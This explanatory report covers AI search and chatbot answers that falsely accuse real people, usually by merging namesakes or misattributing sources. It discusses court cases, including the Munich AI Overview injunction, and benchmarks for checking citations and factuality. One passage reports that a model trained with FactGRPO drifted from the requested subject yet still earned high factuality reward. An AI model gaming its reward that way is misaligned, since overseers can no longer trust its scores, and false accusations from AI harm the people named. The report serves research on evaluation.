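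When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it said he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The crime was invented, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Noyb, a privacy group, complained to the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025. ChatGPT appears to have answered without searching the web, so the case is an example of fabrication by a model rather than misuse of sources. The correct details made the story more convincing, which is a reason not to treat a few verified facts as evidence for the rest of an answer.

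An AI Overview can contain apparent inventions too. In *Murray v. Alphabet*, a Utah man is suing over accusations of sex crimes. According to Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again*, he alleges that the accusations appear only in the AI Overview and that Google's system composed them itself.

Some lawsuits described as cases of invention look more like cases of misattribution. The Minnesota solar company Wolf River and four of its officers sued Google over an AI Overview stating that the state's attorney general had sued the company. A federal court has since returned the case to state court. According to *Large Libel Models*, a Volokh article reposted by Libertarian Guide, the complaint says that none of the linked pages reported such a lawsuit against Wolf River. There was a real lawsuit, though, which Mealey's (2025) describes in *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview*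 as an action against several other solar companies. If the system retrieved a page about that action, it merged Wolf River with the real defendants. The links would fail to support the claim whether the system invented a lawsuit or misattributed a real one, so an unsupported citation doesn't show which error occurred.

Volokh separates suits over "outright hallucination" from those over "mischaracterization". In one mischaracterization suit, Grybniak, who had a real dispute with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleges that Google's AI and xAI's chatbot Grok misdescribed the outcome of that dispute. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* explains that the SEC case concerned rules that do not require proof of fraudulent intent. Volokh observes that Grok seems to have correctly cited the SEC for its statement but wrongly added a federal court ruling. Under the test,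 changing a legal outcome is a misattribution, like turning a charge into a conviction.

### The Munich judgment

The most detailed ruling on a merged answer concerns companies. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted a publishing house and its subsidiary a preliminary injunction against Google (case 26 O 869/26). In January, someone had searched for the publisher's online shop along with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "yes", then described dubious business practices, connected the publishers with other firms and advised readers on what to do.

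A second search six days later produced more accusations. One was that the publisher billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls that never took place. The court found that this claim came from a law firm's warning about a different business. The Overview linked to the warning, which did not mention the publishers.

The court held that the Overview was Google's own statement because it reworded and reorganized the search results and, above all, because it made assertions found in none of the linked pages. The accusations were in the sources, but no page connected the publishers with the other business. The court's finding therefore describes merging exactly, although at first it resembles a finding of fabrication.

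Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does, and should be liable only after someone had reported an obvious violation. It also said that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. The court replied that the Overview was a complete statement that readers could understand without the links. Google could have compared its text with the underlying pages without contacting their owners, but had not done so even after the publishers complained in February. By the time of the hearing, Google was showing different Overviews, including one with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

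Some of the disputed claims may have been based on pages about the publishers themselves. Google pointed to customer reviews complaining of undelivered subscriptions, unjustified reminders and changes of name and web address. The court still prohibited statements that the publishers demanded payment twice and failed to unlock digital content, because anonymous reviews did not prove them true and Google had adopted the claims by putting them into its own words. The injunction is therefore not limited to false statements caused by merging.

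The court rejected some of the publishers' requests. It refused to prohibit a statement that they worked with a debt collector, because the claim was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was false. It also rejected a request about a sentence that appeared in neither Overview.

Like the fictional architect, the publishers could not demand a correction from the source, because the law firm's article was about someone else. The court reasoned that if Google were responsible only for obvious violations, people harmed by less obvious ones could hold nobody accountable.

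Google responded to the ruling by saying that it invests heavily in the quality of AI Overviews and that the vast majority are accurate. In June, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported that the company planned to appeal. According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, Google had one month to do so, but it was not known whether it had. A preliminary injunction is provisional, so full proceedings could still lead to a different result.

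### Whether courts treat the two failures differently

None of these rulings makes liability depend on whether the system misread a source or invented the claim. In September 2025 a Hamburg court applied personality rights law, which the Munich court later used, to a chatbot's fabrication. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, discusses that decision alongside two based on competition law. A Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a provider could be liable for AI answers, and a higher court in Hamm reached a similar conclusion in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

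A Berlin court took a different view on 1 June 2026, in a dispute over trademarks and unfair competition. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court held that users understand AI answers as summaries of other websites, and for that reason declined to treat the answers as the search company's own commercial communication. This reasoning would be harder to apply to a merged accusation, because the summary then contains a statement that none of the websites made.

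In the United States, the main question has been what the company knew. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) points out that the knowledge has to be the company's, not the AI's. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen the letters but accepted that they might have identified the same falsehoods.

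At this stage, a Delaware court asks only whether a claim could possibly succeed, which is a low bar. Adams accepted for now an alleged admission by Google's AI that it had given false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on a system he accuses of constant falsehood. The opinion leaves the new legal questions about AI for later and does not find that Google defamed him.

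In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had defrauded the foundation. Walters had no part in the lawsuit. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, although Nieman Lab's 2024 article describes his suit as successful. According to Adams, the court relied on evidence about the warnings shown to users and found no proof that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect the false answer. The answer's mixture of a real case and an invented accusation did not decide the outcome.

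The distinction could still affect what a plaintiff can prove. Adams lists fabricating a story among the evidence that can point to actual malice. But that rule concerns people who make things up, and courts have not yet decided whether a model's fabrication is evidence of its maker's state of mind. When a model has merged two people, the affected person can send the company a page about each of them. If the false answer keeps appearing after that, the company will find it hard to argue that it could not have checked.

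## Checking whether the cited passage supports the claim

The Munich court held that Google could have compared its Overview with the pages it linked to. Much of the research on automating that comparison builds on two papers, one that defines what it means for a source to support a sentence and another that turns the definition into a score. The resulting check catches many false statements about people, but it can give a perfect score to a sentence that reports a namesake's conviction.

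### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a sentence s as *attributable to identified sources* (AIS) if a typical reader would agree with the statement "According to P, s", where P is the passage offered as its source. A sentence can meet this definition even if P is unreliable.

Many sentences need rewording before anyone can test them. In one example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". Rashkin and colleagues replace such a sentence with its *explicature*, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but makes sense on its own: "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Under the full definition, the system must supply a source, the sentence must make sense in its context,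 the explicature must be a standalone statement, and a typical reader must accept that the source says it.

The context used to interpret an answer includes the user's question. If someone asks about the architect Tobias Renwick, the system might answer, "Tobias Renwick has a fraud conviction", and cite a report on the trial of an accountant with the same name. The explicature, meaning what the answer says in context, should then be "The architect Tobias Renwick has a fraud conviction". The report doesn't support that sentence, so the merged claim fails the full definition.

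Rashkin and colleagues had five people rate each example in two stages. The raters first saw the answer without its source and decided whether they could understand it. Raters who can see the source tend to forgive an unclear pronoun because they can guess its meaning from the source. In the second stage, the raters read the source and judged whether it supported all the information in the answer, counting even a slight change of detail as a failure.

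Some judgements about identity still depend on common sense. The passage about Harrison gives his name and dates and then mentions "his debut solo album". A reader has to assume that "his" means Harrison and not someone the passage doesn't mention. That assumption is nearly always safe within one article, but assuming that a repeated name refers to the same person can fail across articles.

### Citation recall and precision

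In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) replaced the human raters with an entailment model called TRUE. Their benchmark, ALCE, contains 1,000 questions from each of three collections. A system answers each question and cites 100-word passages, and software splits the answer into sentences.

Let s be a sentence and C the passages it cites. Let φ(C, s) be 1 if the entailment model judges that the passages, joined together, support the sentence, and 0 if it doesn't. *Citation recall* measures whether sentences have enough support:

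recall of s = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

*Citation precision* penalizes unnecessary citations. A citation c is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support it without c:

c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

precision of c = 1 if s has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

The answer's recall is the average over its sentences, and its precision is the average over its citations.

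Suppose someone asks about the architect Renwick, and the system answers with three sentences:

1. "Tobias Renwick is an architect whose second library opened in Leeds in May 2018", citing the library article and the bookkeeper article.
2. "Tobias Renwick has a 2019 fraud conviction", citing the trial report.
3. "His libraries have won several prizes", citing the library article.

The first sentence has a recall of 1, because the library article supports it. The second also has a recall of 1, because the trial report says that a Tobias Renwick was guilty of fraud. The third has a recall of 0, because the article mentions no prizes. The answer's recall is 2/3, or 0.67. Of the four citations, the bookkeeper article scores 0 because it is irrelevant to the first sentence, and the citation for the prizes scores 0 because the sentence lacks support. The other two score 1, so precision is 2/4,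 or 0.5.

The invented prizes lower both scores, but the false accusation raises them. Without the second sentence, recall would fall to 1/2 and precision to 1/3. A developer who used these scores to choose between two versions of a system would prefer the one that accuses the architect. Gao and colleagues used a similar selection method when they had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. This raised average recall on one collection from 73.6% to 84.8%, but the method does not favour answers that distinguish between people with the same name.

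ALCE also measures whether answers are correct, but this would not necessarily detect the false accusation. For one of its datasets, correctness is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text, so adding a false sentence does not lower the score.

The second sentence passes because ALCE leaves out a step of the original definition. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) points out that ALCE judges each sentence separately, without working out what a word like "it" refers to. The entailment model receives "Tobias Renwick has a 2019 fraud conviction" and the trial report, but not the question in which the user specified which Renwick they meant.

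Gao and colleagues found that the automatic scores agreed with human judgements 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Researchers still use the measures. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), for example, reports a recall of 61.4% and a precision of 58.1% for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. Neither number measures how many of the supported or unsupported sentences were about the wrong person.

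### What a perfect check could catch

Even an error-free entailment model would miss some misattributions. The table shows how such a model would classify several false statements about the people in the Renwick articles, with each sentence taken as written.

| False statement | Cited passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant Renwick reported Helen Marsh (role swap) | Trial report | Unsupported |
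| The architect spoke Maria Osei's words (wrong speaker) | Library article | Unsupported |
| A jury convicted Colin Dace (changed legal status) | Bookkeeper article | Unsupported |
| Tobias Renwick has a fraud conviction (merging) | Library article | Unsupported |
| The architect Tobias Renwick has a fraud conviction (merging) | Trial report | Unsupported |
| Tobias Renwick has a fraud conviction (merging) | Trial report | Supported |

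A perfect check always detects an answer that swaps two people's roles within one passage, because the passage gives the roles the other way round. It also always detects a quotation given to the wrong speaker and a charge reported as a conviction. It detects an answer that merges two people when the answer cites a page about the wrongly accused person.

The last row is the dangerous one because even a perfect check would miss the error, which is only in whom the reader takes the name to mean. Bing's description of Jeffery Battle had this problem. Its second sentence used only the surname, so a report on the conviction of a different man, Jeffrey Battle, would support it. By contrast, a perfect check would have flagged the "Premium Gold" accusation in the Munich case, because the linked warning never mentioned the publishers.

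Restoring the architect's profession to the sentence solves the problem only if the passage also identifies its subject. Suppose the system had cut the trial report down to "In June 2019 a Hull jury convicted Tobias Renwick of fraud." A strict reader would not accept this as support for a statement about the architect, but would also reject a true statement about the architect's library if that passage omitted his profession. A more lenient reader would accept both. No rule applied to a single passage can get both cases right, because the information that distinguishes the two men is outside the passage.

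Joining the cited passages before checking a claim against them, as ALCE does, can make misattribution harder to detect. If an answer cites one passage about an architect called Tobias Renwick and another about a different Tobias Renwick who committed fraud, the joined text reads like an account of one man.

Separately checking who or what a passage is about helps to some extent. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, built a search system that divides a question into the facts it needs and looks for a passage stating each one. Most of its false matches linked a fact to a passage about something or someone else, often with a nearly identical name. Zhang and Sun therefore required the passage's title to name the right subject or, failing that, a language model to confirm that the passage is about exactly that subject.

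To test the rule, Zhang and Sun deleted key evidence from the collection so that the system should decline to answer. The rule reduced the share of these questions that the system answered anyway from 20.6% to 8.2% on one dataset and from 13.2% to 7.6% on another. On the second dataset, it also reduced the share of answerable questions that the system got right, from 34.1% to 30.8%.

The title rule ignores descriptions in brackets, so pages called "Tobias Renwick (architect)" and "Tobias Renwick (accountant)" would both match a question about either man. It is better suited to names that are similar but not identical. Other methods group claims by person before scoring them.

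### Why actual checkers miss swapped roles

Entailment models can miss a role swap because it leaves almost every word of the source in place, and these models have often relied on shared words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, showed this reliance in four models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of entailment examples. Their test, HANS, has 30,000 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair uses only words from the first, but it follows from the first in only half of the pairs.

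All four models did well on MNLI, but they mostly scored below 10% on the HANS pairs where the second sentence did not follow from the first. Guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs with the subject and object swapped. For example, it accepted that "The lawyer called the judge" follows from "The judge called the lawyer".

The models' training data had few examples showing that a sentence can reuse a source's words without following from it. In MNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in which a sentence made entirely of the source's words followed from the source, and only 261 in which it didn't. About half of those 261 had a negation in the source, such as "I don't care" paired with "I care", so a model could classify them correctly by detecting the negation and still ignore who did what. Training on examples like those in HANS reduced the problem.

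This history still matters because developers still train checkers on MNLI. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) found that models trained on MNLI accepted 94.7% of HANS pairs. Only half the pairs should be accepted, so the models must have accepted at least 89% of the pairs they should have rejected.

A model can also do well on entailment tests with a weak grasp of who or what a sentence is about. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted the nouns from test items and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. GPT-4o kept 56% of it on MNLI and 26% on ANLI, a harder test. Grok 4.7, a newer model that reasons before answering, kept 43% and 38%. The experiment did not test people's names separately, but if a model can answer many MNLI items without the nouns, a good MNLI score does not show that it can tell two people apart.

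#### Language models as judges

Large language models learn from far more varied text than MNLI, so they may not share BERT's weakness. The closest evidence comes from studies of how they process sentences. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) measured the probability each model assigned to a sentence's verb after the people or things involved were changed. Swapping two participants affected the probability less than replacing one of them did, and it had no effect in the smallest model, a version of GPT-2.

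Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared the internal representations of pairs of sentences in four language models. Sentences with similar grammar had similar representations, whether or not the same person did the action. Yet some of the models' attention heads, components that relate words to one another, did encode who acted on whom. This information is therefore available to a model, but it affects the model's representations less than it affects people's judgements. Neither study asked a model to compare a claim with a cited passage, so they suggest why a model judge might miss a swap in who did what to whom, but don't measure how often this happens.

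Automated judges can also miss changes in certainty. *FACTWASH* (2026) examined notes that AI systems write for their own later use, particularly those that turn hearsay into fact. A human reviewer marked 20 notes from a real system as misleading, and a language-model judge missed 14 of them. In its explanations, it often wrote that the note preserved the "core fact". A judge that reasons this way could accept "Dace forged invoices" when the cited article reports only that police have charged him. A larger model did better but still missed some cases.

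A judge may also rely on what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave language models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the two answers matched. When the reference answer was changed to name a different person or thing, the models often rejected candidate answers that matched it. The study tested answer grading, but the same behavior would be a problem when checking citations about a little-known person who has the same name as someone famous.

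A judge can find some errors without relying on the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on answers whose errors people had identified. The judge found 92.3% of the errors with the correct source and 60.7% with no source, presumably because many of them looked implausible. With an unrelated source it found 76.1%, but it also raised nearly three times as many false alarms on error-free answers as it did with the correct source. A merged claim may give a judge fewer clues, because a conviction taken from a genuine court report doesn't look implausible.

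### Results on human-labelled answers

Checkers are difficult to compare because researchers use so many. Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 evaluation metrics in the papers they reviewed. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) puts seven datasets into a common format, with equal numbers of claims that people had labelled as supported and unsupported.

The best checkers had an F1 score of around 80 out of 100, averaged over the two labels. Without special training, large models tended to accept too many unsupported claims. GPT-4 accepted about two-thirds of the unsupported claims from AI search engines when asked for an immediate verdict, and 39% when it reasoned first. A version of GPT-3.5 trained on the benchmark accepted 13%. These models are now old.

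Li and colleagues examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's mistakes. Over 66% came from overlooking details or failing to draw a simple inference. Another 26.8% arose because the human labellers had seen the whole web page, while the model was given only an extract. This second problem is worse when people share a name, because the extract may leave out the sentence that identifies the person.

The standard setup also leaves out the user's question. Li and colleagues gave the checkers only the claim and the evidence, because adding the question or the full answer didn't improve GPT-3.5's results and sometimes made them worse. That choice is sensible for average accuracy, but for questions about people with common names, it removes the text most likely to identify which person the claim is about.

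#### The 2026 audit of eight scorers

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tests whether a checker that works well on one dataset also works on others, using eight automatic scorers and 1,610 claims from four parts of AttributionBench. Five scorers compare texts without any training in judging support: a count of shared words, two embedding models, a blend of words and embeddings, and BERTScore, which matches individual words by meaning. The other three are two entailment models, trained on MNLI and on FEVER (a fact-checking dataset), and MiniCheck, a small model built to check claims against documents.

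The table shows the AUROC of four of these scorers and of a language-model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which Ding and colleagues tested on a smaller sample. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Shared words | BERTScore | MNLI entailment model | MiniCheck | Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
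| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (AI search engines) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA (experts' questions) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

None of the eight automatic scorers was close to the best on all four datasets. The MNLI model was the best on AttributedQA but barely better than guessing on LFQA, where BERTScore came first. Evidence length may be part of the reason, since the evidence averaged 103 words on AttributedQA and 321 on LFQA. Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because the same model was the best of the eight, at 0.80, on HAGRID, which also has long answers but short cited quotations. Not all entailment models do this badly on LFQA, since the one trained on FEVER reached 0.72.

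Ding and colleagues measured each scorer's *regret*, the AUROC lost by using it instead of the best scorer for each dataset. On LFQA, for example, the best scorer reached 0.909 and MiniCheck 0.852, so MiniCheck's regret was 0.057. Its average regret over the four datasets was 0.044, the lowest of the eight scorers. Choosing the scorer for each dataset that did best on the other three gave a much higher average regret of 0.172. Anyone who wants to check statements about people should therefore test the checker on such statements first.

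MiniCheck has done well on biographies in general. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested it on about 3,000 human-labelled facts about 100 subjects, and it was correct 83.1% of the time, compared with 84.3% for GPT-4o. Like the other averages, this one doesn't show how MiniCheck handles namesakes.

The strong results for methods that match words suggest that these datasets contain few role swaps. A role swap barely changes the words, so BERTScore could hardly have reached 0.91 on LFQA if many of the unsupported claims there had been role swaps. Most of them probably differ from their evidence in vocabulary, as invented claims and claims with badly chosen citations usually do. The labels can't confirm this because they record only whether the evidence supports a claim, with no category for the wrong person. For the same reason, we can't calculate any scorer's sensitivity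 to misattribution from this audit. Benchmarks that label errors by type are better suited to that.

#### The confusable-passage test

In another experiment, Ding and colleagues mixed the passages behind an answer with five unrelated passages that shared many of its words, then checked whether a scorer ranked an unrelated passage above all the right ones. This happened for 22.5% of sentences when the scorer counted shared words, 6.6% when it used embeddings, and 41.5% when it used an entailment model, which was tested on a smaller sample.

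These numbers measure how well embeddings match a sentence to the passage it came from, not how well they tell people apart. The misleading passages came from answers to other questions and were not about namesakes, so a scorer could often rule them out by subject matter. A more basic problem is that the test rewards a scorer for finding the source passage even when that passage is about the wrong person. For "Tobias Renwick has a 2019 fraud conviction", the source is the accountant's trial report. A perfect scorer would choose that report and still not reveal that the answer was supposed to be about the architect.

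#### Whether a language-model judge solves the problem

Unlike the MNLI model, Opus 4.8 did not collapse on LFQA, and its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. But it was about 100 times as expensive as the automatic scorers and could give the same item different scores on different runs. Ding and colleagues obtained usable scores for only 408 of the 480 claims they sampled. When they gave the rest a neutral score of 0.5, the results fell slightly but stayed well above chance.

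A second model's agreement is limited evidence that the first is correct, because both can make the same mistake. Ding and colleagues had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 claims. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with each other at 0.83 but with the human labels at only about 0.47. If both models interpret a bare name the same way, both will label the trial report as supporting the claim and miss the mistake about the architect.

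### A broader definition of a good citation

Xu, Qi and colleagues argue that support from the cited passage is too narrow a standard. Under AIS and ALCE, a citation's score depends only on the sentence and the passages it cites. *CiteEval* also takes into account every passage that the system retrieved, the full answer and the question:

AIS rating = support(cited passages, sentence)

CiteEval rating = quality(cited passages, given all retrieved passages, the full answer and the question)

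Human annotators first decide whether each sentence came from the retrieved passages, the user's question, earlier reasoning in the answer, or the model's own knowledge. If it came from the passages, they mark which citations to delete or add and why, for example because a citation is misleading or redundant, or because a more credible source is available. They then rate the sentence's citations from 1 to 5.

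Xu, Qi and colleagues collected such ratings for 1,200 answers. Annotators gave the top rating to 62.0% of the sentences they rated and the lowest to 10.3%. They marked 6.9% of citations for deletion because they found them misleading.

This approach is better suited to merged claims. An annotator who reads the question about the architect, the library article and the trial report together can see that they involve two men called Renwick and mark the trial report as misleading. But the guidelines have no separate category for the wrong person, so the published ratings don't show how often annotators noticed that a source was about someone else.

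Xu, Qi and colleagues also built an automatic version on GPT-4o. Its scores for individual sentences correlated at 0.73 with the human ratings, compared with 0.41 for an ALCE-type recall score. The stronger model doesn't explain the whole difference, because an older support test reached only 0.45 with the same GPT-4o. The comparison still favours *CiteEval*, since the human raters followed its guidelines and rewarded qualities that the older scores weren't designed to measure.

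The broader definition can miss fabrications. If annotators decide that a sentence came only from the model's own knowledge, they don't rate its citations, on the grounds that no retrieved passage could have supported it. An invented lawsuit against the architect could therefore go unscored, whereas ALCE would count it as unsupported. A developer who uses *CiteEval* to catch merged claims needs to count the excluded sentences separately.

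*CiteEval* has a second mode that rates only sentences with citations, because people outside the company usually see only the cited pages. If an answer about the architect cites only the trial report, a reader using that mode sees the question and the accountant's conviction, but not the library article that would show there are two people named Tobias Renwick.

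## Checking that every claim is about the same person

Checking an answer one sentence at a time can fail to catch a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name, because each check leaves out the rest of the answer, which shows whom it is about. Many checkers also split sentences into shorter claims, which removes more of the text that identifies the person. Grouping the claims by person before checking them can recover some of this context.

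### How FActScore loses the person

The best-known method that splits answers this way is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model divides an answer into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each contain one piece of information. A checker then looks for each fact in a knowledge source, usually Wikipedia. For an answer y:

FActScore(y) = atomic facts in y that the knowledge source supports ÷ all atomic facts in y

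*OpenFActScore* (2025) notes that FActScore measures only precision, so an answer isn't penalised for leaving facts out. For the original human-labelled data, Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and had three models write a biography of each. Annotators corrected the lists of atomic facts taken from the biographies and checked each fact against Wikipedia.

Splitting an answer into separate facts helps to locate errors in a long text, but because the checker looks up each fact separately, it can find support for one fact on one person's page and for the next on a namesake's. In an example from *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024), Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The swimmer Dick Hanley was born in 1936, but it was another Dick Hanley, known for American football, who died in 1970. Wikipedia supported every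 fact in the biography, so the biography's FActScore was 100%, although it described a man who never existed.

### Grouping the facts by person

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore (the D is for "disambiguation"), adds two steps. It first puts two facts in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge would think they were about the same individual. For each group, it then finds the person whose page supports the most facts, and checks the whole group against that page alone. If the answer has N groups, and s₁ is the number of facts in the first group that its chosen page supports, s₂ the number in the second, and so on:

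D-FActScore(y) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) ÷ all atomic facts in y

Two facts from the Hanley biography are enough to show the difference. A reader would take both to be about the same man, so they form one group.

| Fact | Any Wikipedia page | Swimmer's page only | Football page only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dick Hanley was born in 1936 | Supported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Dick Hanley died on 16 December 1970 | Supported | Unsupported | Supported |
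| Score | FActScore 2/2 = 100% | D-FActScore 1/2 = 50% | D-FActScore 1/2 = 50% |

Whichever page the method chooses, one fact fails. If the biography had introduced a swimmer and a football man separately, the facts would have formed two groups and both scores would be 100%. D-FActScore therefore penalizes an answer for presenting several namesakes as one person, but not for covering more than one of them.

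A biography of John Hemming in the same study combined details about three people. It opened with the explorer and historian of the Amazon, born in 1935, then gave him a second Hemming's school and a third Hemming's physics degree. The biography scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

D-FActScore has two drawbacks for detecting false accusations. It counts all facts equally, so an answer with 19 correct facts about the architect and one false claim of a fraud conviction would still score 95%. It also scores the answer against whichever page fits it best, which may not be the page of the person the user asked about. If someone asks about the architect and the answer is entirely about the accountant, it will be compared with the accountant's page and get a perfect score.

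Something similar can happen when developers use such scores in training. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) gives examples in which answers from a model trained with one such method, FactGRPO, drifted from the requested subject but still earned a high reward for factuality.

### The AmbigBio experiment

To find out how often models produce biographies like Hanley's, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list people who share a name. In this collection, called AmbigBio, each name belonged to 4.6 people on average. For each name, a search returned five 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and a model had to write a biography using and citing only those passages. The passages kept their titles, including labels such as "(swimmer)", so the models often had the information they needed to tell the people apart.

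Three freelance fact-checkers scored 300 of the biographies, 100 from each of three models. For each biography, they first decided how many people it seemed to describe, without looking at Wikipedia, and then checked its facts. A typical biography had 21 facts. The table also shows how many people the biographies actually drew on.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap | People a reader would see | People in the facts |
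|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scores 2.9 points higher than Tulu on FActScore but 4.8 points lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama often copied sentences from the passages, so nearly all its facts were genuine, while Tulu copied less but was better at separating the people. A developer who relied on FActScore would have chosen Llama, even though it mixed people up more.

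Llama's gap of 16.4 points amounts to three or four facts in a typical biography. Merging may not explain all of it. FActScore accepted support for a fact from any Wikipedia page, but D-FActScore counted only the person's own page, so a true fact that appeared only on another page would also widen the gap. This may explain part of ChatGPT's 6.2-point gap, since its biographies seemed to describe almost as many people as they drew on.

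When two annotators scored the same biography, as they did for 10% of them, they agreed on how many people it seemed to describe 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. They agreed less often on individual facts, 74% to 85% of the time.

Chiang and Lee also automated the procedure, using GPT-3.5 to split and group the facts and ChatGPT to check them. The automatic version ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did, and its scores for individual biographies correlated with theirs at 0.75. But it was too lenient. It found a gap of only 8.9 points between Llama's two scores, about half the gap the annotators found, and a gap of 2.4 points for ChatGPT, where the annotators found 6.2.

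In a larger automatic run on all 500 names, Llama-70b scored only 0.4 points higher on D-FActScore than the 13b version when the prompt contained examples with shared names. With other examples, the difference was 2.4 points. All these models date from 2023, so the scores don't estimate how current systems would perform. But the flaw in FActScore doesn't depend on the model, since the metric would give the Hanley biography 100% whichever system had written it.

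### Questions that fit several people

AmbigBio requires whole biographies. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) tested shorter answers on a much larger scale in *AmbigDocs*. Their benchmark contains 36,098 questions about names shared by several people, places or things (102,624 namesakes in total). To build it, they looked for passages about two namesakes that covered similar topics, and had a language model write a question that each passage answers differently. They then searched the other namesakes' passages for more answers to that question.

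Lee and colleagues sort the models' answers into five types. One question is when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930.

| Type | What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every answer, each with its full name | Felix Grundy served 1829–1838 and Joseph R. Grundy 1929–1930 |
| Partial | Some of the answers, with full names | Felix Grundy served 1829–1838 |
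| Ambiguous | One answer under the shared name | Senator Grundy served 1829–1838 |
| Merged | Several answers under the shared name | Senator Grundy served 1929–1930, and again 1829–1838 |
| No answer | None of the answers | The context does not provide this |

The merged example is a shortened version of an answer from Llama2-7b, in which the senator's two terms were nearly a century apart. When the models received only passages that contained an answer, about a fifth of their answers were merged. Lee and colleagues then put two worked examples of complete answers in the prompt.

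| Model | Merged | Merged, with examples | Complete | Complete, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21.0% | 12.8% | 38.9% | 58.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.2% | 18.6% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama2-13b | 23.0% | 22.7% | 12.9% | 21.5% |
| Llama2-7b | 21.0% | 21.7% | 26.9% | 20.3% |
| Mistral-7b | 18.9% | 18.9% | 32.8% | 43.5% |

The examples substantially reduced merging only in GPT-4, which Lee and colleagues tested on 500 of the 7,220 questions. The models they tested also date from 2023.

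The share of merged answers understates the risk to a person with a criminal namesake. Suppose someone asks whether Tobias Renwick has a criminal record, meaning the architect, and the system replies that he has a fraud conviction. The reply gives one answer under the shared name, so it counts as ambiguous rather than merged, but it is as damaging to the architect as a merged answer.

An answer can also get full marks when it swaps the facts about two people. One of the benchmark's measures, entity-answer recall, multiplies the share of a namesake's identifying words that appear in the answer by the share of the correct answer's words that appear, then averages the results over all the namesakes. It doesn't check whether each fact is attached to the right person. "Felix Grundy served from 1929 to 1930, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1829 to 1838" swaps the two men's dates but contains all the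 right words. In a footnote, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that swapping could inflate scores, but they found no swapped answers when they inspected 600 outputs. The automatic sorting of answers into five types has the same weakness and would label the Grundy sentence complete.

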